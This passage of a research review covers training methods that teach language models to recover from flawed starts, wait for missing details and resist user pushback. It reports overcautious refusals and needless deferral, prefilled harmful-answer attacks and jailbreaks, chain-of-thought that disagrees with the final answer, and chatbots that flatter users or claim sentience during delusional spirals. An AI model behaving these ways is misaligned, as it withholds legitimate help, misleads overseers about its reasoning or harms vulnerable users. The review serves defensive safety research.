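The training worked best on the kind of attack it imitated, but it also helped against the others. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the figures leave out milder failures. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The new model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

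None of these harmful starts was longer than the ones in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones on models with this type of training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with 0 to 1.3 percent for the original model. The recovery-trained model was still far from reliable. The test looked for typical refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed a slower or unusually worded recovery.

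The improvement was also fragile. After a 100-token harmful start, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 90 percent of the time, but fifty steps of harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca cut that to 10 percent. One automated attack that rewrites the request succeeded 94 percent of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92 percent against the original.

The evidence on overcorrection is mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that recovery training substantially increases refusals of harmless requests, and they report such an increase for Llama 2, but their figures for Gemma-2 show none. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Gemma-2 refused 14.0 percent before the training and 12.8 percent after.

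### RECAP: flawed reasoning in both directions

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, so a bad start can occur there too. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, October 2025, revised August 2026) presents RECAP, a training method for this problem.

They first showed how readily models follow reasoning they didn't write. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from there. On average, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58 to 37 percent. Conversely, when the least safe model continued from the safest model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14 to 51 percent.

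RECAP uses both harmful and harmless requests, and for half of them it starts the chain of thought with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning. For a harmful request, the researchers sampled five chains of thought from a model with weak safety training and kept one that a safety classifier marked as unsafe or, if it marked none, the one it scored as least likely to be safe. For a harmless request, the flawed reasoning is overly cautious. To produce it, they fine-tuned the same model on safety data alone, which made it refuse far too often, and saved its reasoning.

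In one example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The chain of thought starts, "I should refuse answering the question as it is unsafe." A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning followed this reasoning and refused. The RECAP model began with the same words but then explained several ways to stop the program.

RECAP uses flawed starts with both harmful and harmless requests, which removes a possible shortcut. If only harmful requests came with borrowed reasoning, the model could learn to refuse whenever it continued from such reasoning, much as BlenderBot learned to apologise when a persona was missing. With RECAP, the right response after a flawed start may be to refuse or to help, so the model has to take account of the request.

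RECAP uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as Han and colleagues, with groups of 16 attempts at each request. The advantage of attempt $i$, which sets how much more or less likely training makes it, depends on the reward $R_i$ for its final answer:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and 4 of the 16 attempts recover from the flawed start. Each of those 4 has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other 12 has about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, the method discards the request because there is nothing to compare. The calculation excludes the flawed reasoning because the model didn't write it. Peng and colleagues based the reward on a safety classifier for harmful requests, a language model that checked for needless refusals for harmless ones, and a check of the final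 result for mathematics.

The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no flawed starts. The researchers trained two models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on reasoning from its own model. The next table compares them with versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests. It shows the percentage of safe answers for the first four tests, of helpful answers for the next two and of problems solved for the last three.

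| Test | Llama-8B: original | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Qwen-14B: original | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same with a flawed start | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
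| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was already enough for plainly harmful requests. RECAP helped most after flawed starts, as expected, and on disguised requests, where nobody had tampered with the reasoning. In a sample of 250 responses, three human judges rated 92.8 percent of RECAP's answers safe, compared with 82.0 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. The models kept their mathematical ability, but the small gains may not mean much. On AIME, the smaller model's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to one of 30 problems.

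RECAP-trained models also change course more often on their own. On WildJailbreak, their chain of thought contained a reconsideration in 74.2 percent of cases, compared with 43.9 percent after ordinary training. In tests with a flawed start, more than two thirds of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, rather than immediately after the flawed start ended.

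### What the flawed starts contribute

Peng and colleagues trained the smaller model without mathematics, used flawed starts only for harmful requests, and varied the share of those requests that had one. Safe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 69.2 percent with no flawed starts to 79.3 percent when half of the harmful requests had one and 85.8 percent when three quarters did. The figure fell to 80.4 percent when all of them did, perhaps because the model was no longer trained to start safely on its own. Prefilling responses to harmful requests with good reasoning worked worse than using no prefilled reasoning. The model could get its reward by following the good start and had nothing to correct.

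These experiments cast some doubt on how much the overcautious starts matter. When half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones had flawed starts, the model gave helpful answers to 92.0 percent of XSTest, about the same as the 91.9 percent for full RECAP, though the full version also trained on mathematics. The case for recovery in both directions is sensible, but Peng and colleagues did not test the overcautious starts separately.

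The apparent reduction in needless refusals also depends on the comparison. In the main experiment, the smaller model scored 14 points higher on XSTest with RECAP than with ordinary reinforcement learning. When a yes-or-no safety reward replaced the graded one, ordinary training did much better and the gap shrank to 6 points. The larger model showed no gap. These results are better evidence that RECAP avoided the overcorrection ordinary training sometimes caused than that it reliably makes models more helpful.

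Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with an older method that teaches a model to write a special reset marker and begin its answer again. After flawed starts, the model trained to reset gave safe answers 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for RECAP. The reset model was also less helpful on XSTest, at 75.0 percent.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that a fixed set of flawed starts covers few of the errors a model makes, and that these errors change during training. Their method has the model practise on its own mistakes instead of borrowed ones. A safety classifier reads the model's chain of thought token by token. If it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and stores the shortened reasoning as a starting point for later practice. New examples replace the oldest ones. The researchers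 report that models trained this way recover from unsafe reasoning better than their comparison models, including RECAP.

RECAP's reward has a different weakness in that it depends only on the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade et al., 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer disagree about safety. For one 8-billion-parameter model without RECAP training, the rate of disagreement on harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 33.2 percent after a flawed start. Usually the reasoning was unsafe and the answer was safe. The paper's method also rewards safe reasoning.

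The two groups would judge some of the same responses differently. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, an attacker replaced the whole chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, and the smaller RECAP model still answered safely 98.1 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues count this as robustness, but under Zhou and colleagues' measure it would be an inconsistency. Ignoring bad reasoning is useful when someone else wrote it, but when the model wrote it, the mismatch makes its chain of thought a poor guide to its answers. A user who can read the reasoning may also find harmful instructions there.

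### Any-Depth Alignment: using what the model has already learned

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, which uses signals of harm already present inside a model, whereas recovery training assumes that the model needs new examples to turn back. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Chat models read a few special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. In safety training, refusals come directly after these tokens, and the researchers found that inserting the tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

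One version of the method checks the response at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. The system copies the response so far, adds the markers and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

The other version needs no extra writing. It calculates the probability of harm as $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at the inserted marker. The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ on about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations. This classifier, called a linear probe, was over 99.5 percent accurate on further conversations of the same kind.

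The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures shows the range of refusal rates across four sets of harmful requests, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The last column shows how often each system refused or flagged XSTest's harmless requests.

| System | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
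| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Separate safety classifier (Granite Guardian) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Inserted markers | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The probe almost never missed a harmful answer, but the last column understates how often users would meet needless refusals. For the systems that check a response as the model writes it, that column counts only harmless responses that the check flagged. These systems can stop a response but cannot reverse a refusal, so the original model's needless refusals would remain.

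Inserting the markers works best on models with strong safety training. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but the markers raised its refusal rate to over 95 percent, even after 500 tokens. The markers worked less well on a DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected nearly all of its harmful answers. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma-2, the probe still caught more than 99 percent of harmful answers with a 100-token start, while recovery training had failed the same test after 50 steps.

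Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside a model after a harmful start. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) argues that the model no longer recognises the harmful intent. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that as the answer grew longer, harmful and harmless conversations became harder to tell apart at its last token but easier to tell apart at an inserted marker. The information therefore seems to remain in the model without affecting the next word. A probe alone couldn't show that the model can use this information, but the refusals that follow the markers suggest that it can.

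Work on fine-tuning also supports this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened them, and that starting a response with "I'm sorry" also helped a great deal. Neither would teach a model much that is new about what is harmful, so recovery examples probably work mainly by teaching the model to act on distinctions it can already make. That would also explain why Qi and colleagues needed only 256 of them.

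Any-Depth Alignment runs quickly. For a response of 10,000 tokens, one probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, while a separate safety classifier, which has to read the whole text, takes nearly 500. But anyone who runs an open model can switch the method off, just as they can with BlenderBot's safety layer. The probe also needs access to the model's internal state, and the user may see some harmful text before the system stops the answer.

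A system that only stops responses is a strong alternative to recovery training for a company that runs its own assistant and mainly wants to block harmful answers. It is much less useful for other breakdowns, because it cannot fix a reply that starts out overcautious about a harmless question, or write the next turn for a user who needs more than a refusal.

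## Found in Conversation: learning to handle incomplete and misunderstood requests

People often start with a vague request and add the details over several messages. Language models tend to guess the missing details, answer too early and keep building on the wrong answer even after the user provides the real ones. The user may not notice the misunderstanding until the model has finished the wrong task. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six tasks and found that splitting a request into several messages lowered their scores by an average of 39 percent.

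### Splitting a request into pieces

Laban and Hayashi took complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into short messages that together contain the same information. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that some melt.

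A model that responds after the fourth message will answer three hours. It has to abandon that answer after the fifth message, which changes the correct answer to five hours because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces, chose which one to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. Each conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The tasks were programming, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, describing tables and summarising documents. The experiment produced over 200,000 conversations from 600 instructions, with ten runs of each version.

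The researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bullet list in a single message. The models averaged 95.1 percent of their performance on the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm and most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. A wrong early guess did not directly lower a model's score, because the model could try again after the next message.

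Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' scores in their best runs fell by 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Turning off random sampling did not solve the problem. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the request into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

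Repeating the user's information helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 percent with the original instructions and 59.1 percent when they were split into pieces. Adding a final message that restated all the pieces raised the lower score to 76.6 percent, but a real system can't predict which message will be the last. Restating the earlier pieces in every message raised the score from 59.1 to only 65.3 percent.

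Newer models still have this weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks adapted from the same benchmark. Average accuracy fell from 91.7 percent with one message to 55.4 percent with several. Programming was a partial exception, as GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96 to 93 percent there, compared with a fall from 94 to 43 percent on database queries.

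### Building conversations in which the model waits

In *Found in Conversation*, published in May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five open models to wait for missing information. They used GPT-4o to split each problem from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, into three to eight pieces. They kept a problem only if the models they planned to train did about as well when given the pieces as a bullet list, even in random order, as when given the original wording.

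In each training conversation, the target reply needs to be a deferral until the last piece of the request arrives, and a full solution after that. In a deferral, the model holds back its answer and either says that information is missing or asks for it.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the deferrals. The researchers varied their length, tone and format, and made about 45 percent of them questions and the rest statements, because a model that saw the same sentence every time might memorise it. Early in a conversation the deferrals are general, because the model can't yet tell what is missing. Later ones may ask for a specific detail, such as a price, but only if GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, confirmed that the detail was missing and necessary.

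The researchers trained each model's final reply on its own correct solutions to the bullet-list version of each problem. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept the correct ones and used a different one in each pass through the data. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own solutions, so training on them changes its way of writing less than training on textbook answers would. For the few problems a model never solved, they used the reference solution from GSM8K.

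The loss covers everything the assistant wrote, because these conversations contain no failed turn to mask. The conversations show the model how to avoid misunderstandings, not how to recover from them.

### Why the model then waits too long

Supervised fine-tuning on these conversations raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on split problems from 44.7 to 55.6 percent, well short of the 71.5 percent it scored with the bullet list. Chen, Wu and Leskovec write that the fine-tuned model deferred too often and could keep asking for information after the user had supplied everything. This is a form of overcorrection, like BlenderBot's misplaced apologies.

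They attribute it to training on fixed, pre-written conversations. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may differ from the ones in the training data. The mix of target replies may also contribute. In a conversation of five pieces, four of the target replies are deferrals, so a model that is unsure whether it has everything will usually match the target by waiting.

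### Learning from the single-message version

The second stage of training relies on the model's existing ability to solve most of these problems when it sees all the pieces at once. Chen, Wu and Leskovec use a form of distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the predictions of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the original model and reads the bullet list. The student starts as the fine-tuned version of the same model and reads the conversation, including deferrals it has just written itself.

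The teacher first writes a solution $y$ to the bullet-list version. Both versions then predict each token of that solution from the tokens before it, and training reduces the difference between their predictions:

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{JS}}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_t,\,p^{\text{student}}_t\right)$$

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

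Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare models before and after safety training. $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far two predictions are from their average and is 0 when they are identical.

In an invented example, the final reply can begin in only two ways, by starting the calculation or by asking for more information. The teacher, which has all the facts, gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that defers too often gives 0.3 and 0.7. The average of the two distributions is 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.21. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Training therefore corrects needless deferral at the point where the student either starts to answer or asks for more information.

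The loss covers only the final reply. The student's earlier replies stay in its input but are not trained on, so it learns to wait entirely from the first stage. Accuracy depends heavily on the student writing these earlier replies itself. When pre-written deferrals replaced them, the second stage raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B only from 55.6 to 60.0 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the full method.

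### Results on maths problems

To measure success, Chen, Wu and Leskovec use a recovery rate, the share of the original gap that training closes:

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{before}}}$$

$S$ is accuracy on the split problems and $C$ is accuracy on the bullet list. In another invented example, a model solves 80 percent of problems given as a bullet list in a single message and 50 percent of the same problems when they are split, and training raises its accuracy on the split problems to 74 percent. Training recovers 24 of the 30 percentage points lost, so the recovery rate is 80 percent. The trained model also reaches 74/80, or 92.5 percent, of its old single-message score, but this measure makes training look more effective because the untrained model already reached 62.5 percent.

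The table shows accuracy on 103 test problems, with ten conversations for each.

| Model | In pieces: before | In pieces: after | Bullet list: before | Bullet list: after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 82.6% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82% |
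| Phi-4 (14B) | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 75% |

All five models improved by far more than chance variation would explain. The recovery rate overstates the result for Llama-3.2-3B, because its accuracy on the bullet list fell by 7.6 points and the formula uses the score from before training. The four larger models lost at most 4.4 points on single messages, and their confidence intervals before and after training overlap.

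The trained models were also less likely than the original ones to fail to answer once they had all the information. The share of conversations with no answer after the last piece of information fell from 22.2 to 3.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and was below 3.5 percent for every trained model. The researchers do not report this share for models that had only the first stage of training, so their explanation of why supervised fine-tuning falls short is based mainly on its lower accuracy.

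Telling a model to wait was much less effective than training it. A system prompt with this instruction lowered accuracy for three of the five models and raised it by about 7 points for the other two. Having Llama-3.1-8B judge at each turn whether it had enough information cut its accuracy to 4.4 percent. Standard distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B also failed, lowering the smaller model's accuracy from 39.2 to 30.7 percent, perhaps because the teacher had the same weakness.

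The method depends little on GPT-4o-mini's deferrals. Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.1 percent when it was trained on deferrals it had generated itself. GPT-4o-mini's deferrals contained requests for more specific details, which may make the conversation easier for the user even if the final answer is the same.

### Other tasks and ordinary conversation

To test whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks, Chen, Wu and Leskovec took the models trained on maths and briefly fine-tuned them on database queries (96 to 201 examples) and calls to software tools (45 to 67 examples), training only on the final reply. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split requests rose from 31.4 to 62.0 percent for databases and from 45.0 to 84.9 percent for tools, close to its single-message scores of 65.4 and 89.6 percent.

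The models must have carried over their waiting behaviour from maths, since the new examples did not train it, but it is harder to tell how much this contributed to their scores. Phi-4 rose from 29.9 to 89.0 percent on tool calls, far above its original single-message score of 67.3 percent, because the new examples also taught it the strict format the test requires. A fair comparison would give the same examples to a model without the maths training, but the researchers do not report one.

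These tests measure task accuracy, not safety. A model could wait for every detail of a harmful request and then carry it out. A developer who used this method would need to retest the model's refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken them even when the training data is harmless.

The effect on ordinary conversation is also unknown. The training data contained only split maths problems, and the single-message tests also used maths. A missing number makes a maths problem impossible to solve, but someone who asks for a dinner idea usually wants a suggestion before a list of questions about ingredients. The researchers counted a deferral as needless only if it came after the user had revealed everything, so they would not have noticed a model that asked too many questions about a request it could already answer well enough.

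The simulated user was cooperative and didn't normally take anything back. In an additional test, the user first stated wrong numbers and corrected them later. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5 percent of these problems, compared with 71.0 percent of the same problems without corrections. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 20 problems.

Changes of mind can be harder for a model to follow. In one of Chen, Chen and colleagues' examples, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. In split conversations, their eight models averaged 55.4 percent accuracy when nobody mentioned a change, 49.9 percent when the user accepted one and 47.4 percent when the user rejected one. Many new errors contained the rejected or outdated requirement. Even two messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered accuracy to 51.0 percent.

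Chen, Chen and colleagues adapted self-distillation to this problem. Their teacher reads a single message containing only the requirements that still apply, which specifies two bags if the user accepted the change and four if not. The student reads the whole conversation and writes the final answer itself, and the loss compares the teacher's and student's predictions for each token of that answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points across four models and four types of task. Writing the teacher's message requires knowing exactly what the user decided, which is easy in a constructed conversation but much harder in a real one.

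### Can training alone close the gap?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, published in February 2026 by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, argues that larger models or better training alone cannot solve the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

$$P(\text{response}\mid\text{conversation})=\sum_{I}P(\text{response}\mid I)\;P(I\mid\text{conversation})$$

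The sum runs over everything the user might intend, $I$. In an invented example, a model that understands 60 percent of requests and carries out 95 percent of those will succeed about 57 percent of the time. Perfect execution would raise that only to 60 percent.

According to Liu, Zhu and colleagues, models misunderstand users because users leave things out. Two users can write the same words and mean different things, and no model can recover a detail that isn't in the conversation. A model therefore assumes what an average user would want, and a larger model only predicts the average user better. As evidence, they point out that in Laban and Hayashi's results, models of very different sizes lose a similar share of their performance.

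They also defend early guesses, arguing that guessing is often reasonable because training rewards models for being helpful and users usually expect a provisional answer. They leave the model unchanged and add a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as a complete request before the first model sees it. The mediator follows written guidelines that another model derived from a few pairs, each containing a failed conversation and a successful single message.

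The mediator raised average accuracy on four tasks from 53.6 to 73.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 48.5 to 72.6 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini still fell short of the 86.9 percent it scored with complete instructions. A system that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them later reached only 56.5 percent, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

The argument holds for details that the user never gives. In the snowball problem, a model couldn't know before the last message that the snowballs melt, however it was trained. But it could learn not to assume that they don't melt, and the first stage of Found in Conversation trains models to do this.

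The argument no longer fits the benchmark after the last message, because the conversation then contains every detail. Models do nearly as well with the same pieces in a list as with the original instruction. The mediator's success also suggests that the missing facts are already in the conversation, since that is its only source for them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the raw information but fails to work out how to apply it.

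*Found in Conversation* therefore contradicts the broad claim about training, at least for small models and maths problems, where it closed 75 to 100 percent of the gap. *TurnWise* (2026) also reports significant improvements from training open models on synthetic multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues assume a "frozen" model, whose parameters don't change, in their formal argument and suggest fine-tuning the mediator as future work.

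Their point about individual users still holds, because Found in Conversation was trained and tested with a simulated user who eventually revealed everything, while a real user may never mention a preference that seems obvious to them. A model could learn such preferences from earlier conversations, as the mediator is meant to, or it could ask. Neither paper tested whether people prefer a model that asks first or one that makes a provisional guess. The answer probably depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

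### Finding the reply that went wrong

Training a model to wait does not help once it has misunderstood. Recovery is easier if the model, or a developer collecting examples of breakdowns, can find where the misunderstanding began.

Some of the harm comes from the model's own earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 split conversations with the same user messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Average performance rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was almost the same when the replacement text was as long as the original replies, so a shorter conversation does not explain the gain.

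They then took 237 conversations in which splitting the request had lowered the score, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. This suggests that deleting everything the model has written is a crude remedy. It does not show that a single bad reply caused most of the failures, because these conversations had about six replies each to try, and a change can help by luck.

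*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) presents a method called Loci for finding the mistaken interpretation. It treats each exchange as a restriction on what the user could want. If a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the model records "before 6 p.m.", the model rules out the right flight and every later suggestion will be wrong. The user's rejection of a suggestion shows that the model misunderstood something, but not in which exchange.

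Loci considers every remaining possibility and asks which recorded restrictions would have to be wrong if that were what the user wanted. The score for restriction $i$ is

$$c_i=\sum_{x} b(x)\,\big[1-\ell_i(x)\big]$$

where $b(x)$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the restriction allows that option and 0 if it rules it out. For an invented example, suppose the model has recorded "before 6 p.m." and "direct flights only". After the rejection, the remaining options are a direct evening flight with probability 0.6, an evening flight with a stop with probability 0.3 and a morning flight with a stop with probability 0.1. The time restriction rules out the first two and scores 0.9. The restriction to direct flights rules out the last two and scores 0.4. The scores add up to more than 1 because both restrictions could be wrong.

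The system then deletes a restriction with a high score, asks the user to confirm one with a medium score and keeps the rest. Morosini and colleagues tested it on games of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B both asked the questions and played the user. After a first wrong guess, Loci took an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer. Checking the most recent restriction first took 20.2, and starting over took 41.8.

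Llama 3.1 8B was much worse at finding its own mistakes. When Loci, rather than the model, chose which restrictions to check, recovery took 41 percent fewer interactions on average. The model may have repeated its original misinterpretations when it looked for the cause.

Loci changes how a system handles a conversation without training the model. It might help developers decide where in a failed conversation to place a recovery response, but Morosini and colleagues did not test this. It needs a complete list of what the user might want, and it assumes that the user's wishes stay the same and that the answers to its checks are reliable. A flight search can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a conversation about a personal problem cannot.

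### When the user questions an answer

Often the user notices the mistake and starts the repair. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (April 2026), Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied how five models respond. They used 2,511 maths questions with an answer and 2,600 without one, usually because necessary information was missing or made no sense. After each answer, a simulated user either asked "Are you sure?", repeated the model's answer and asked whether it was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", although 36 was never the right answer.

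The models rarely started a repair themselves. On questions without an answer, they responded appropriately only 18 to 45 percent of the time and otherwise usually gave a number. Between 42 percent (Phi-4) and 70 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of these wrong answers still mentioned a problem with the question.

The follow-ups affected the models very differently. The next table shows the range across the three follow-ups for questions that have an answer.

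| Model | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o hardly ever gave up a correct answer, but it repeated most of its wrong ones when the user had good reason to doubt them. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers but abandoned many correct ones. The figures for wrong answers are less certain because the stronger models made few mistakes on these questions, with Claude making only about 50.

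The fifth model's results depended heavily on the user's wording. This model, Mistral-7B, kept 92.2 percent of its correct answers when the user repeated the answer and asked whether it was right, but only 63.1 percent when the user suggested 36.

Claude was no longer stable on questions without an answer. It gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times, and did so about 200 times as often after the misleading suggestion as after the other follow-ups. Phi-4, DeepSeek and Mistral also accepted the suggestion more often when the question had no answer, but GPT-4o showed almost no tendency to accept it. A model with no good answer of its own may be easier to persuade. This could also matter in personal advice, where there is often no answer to check.

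The study tested valid doubts but not valid corrections, because the user never supplied the right answer. A model that ignores "Are you sure?" might still accept a correct number or a clear explanation of its mistake. The models were also fairly old when the study appeared, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current ones behave.

Found in Conversation does not train a model to handle such challenges. All of its training conversations end with enough information to solve the problem, so the model never practises concluding that a question has no answer. Its simulated user also does not dispute calculations. In the test with corrected numbers, the user changed facts about the problem, and the model should normally accept such changes.

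If a user writes that the shoes cost $320, not $250, the model should use the new price. But if the user claims that two pairs at $320 cost $600, it should check the sum and keep its answer of $640. Training data would need both valid and mistaken corrections in similar wording, much like the mixture of valid and invalid objections that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used.

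## OpenAI's 2025 update for conversations with people in distress

A user with a delusion may reject every correction, and a model that then agrees can strengthen the belief. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to such users and to others in distress. More than 170 clinicians contributed. OpenAI published test scores for the model before and after the update, but very little about its training examples.

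### Delusions and long conversations

Delusions, which are fixed beliefs that a person keeps despite evidence against them, are a symptom of psychosis, as are hallucinations and disorganised thinking. In the summer of 2025, newspapers described people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots, and lawsuits against OpenAI followed. The popular name for this, "AI psychosis", is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether it should become a diagnosis, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause the symptoms.

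*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. The logs don't show whether these messages kept people talking or long conversations produced more of them. Many participants came from a support group, so the figures don't show how common such conversations are.

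According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early benchmark with simulated users, many cases start with harmless use. The user then begins to see patterns and wants the chatbot to confirm them. As this drift continues, the belief hardens, and the chatbot may become the user's only confidant.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) explains that clinical guidance for psychosis recommends acknowledging a person's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it, then directing them towards coping, safety and professional help. This approach, called non-collusive empathy, is a harder recovery response to write than an apology or a refusal because it has to accept one part of the user's message and reject another.

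### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

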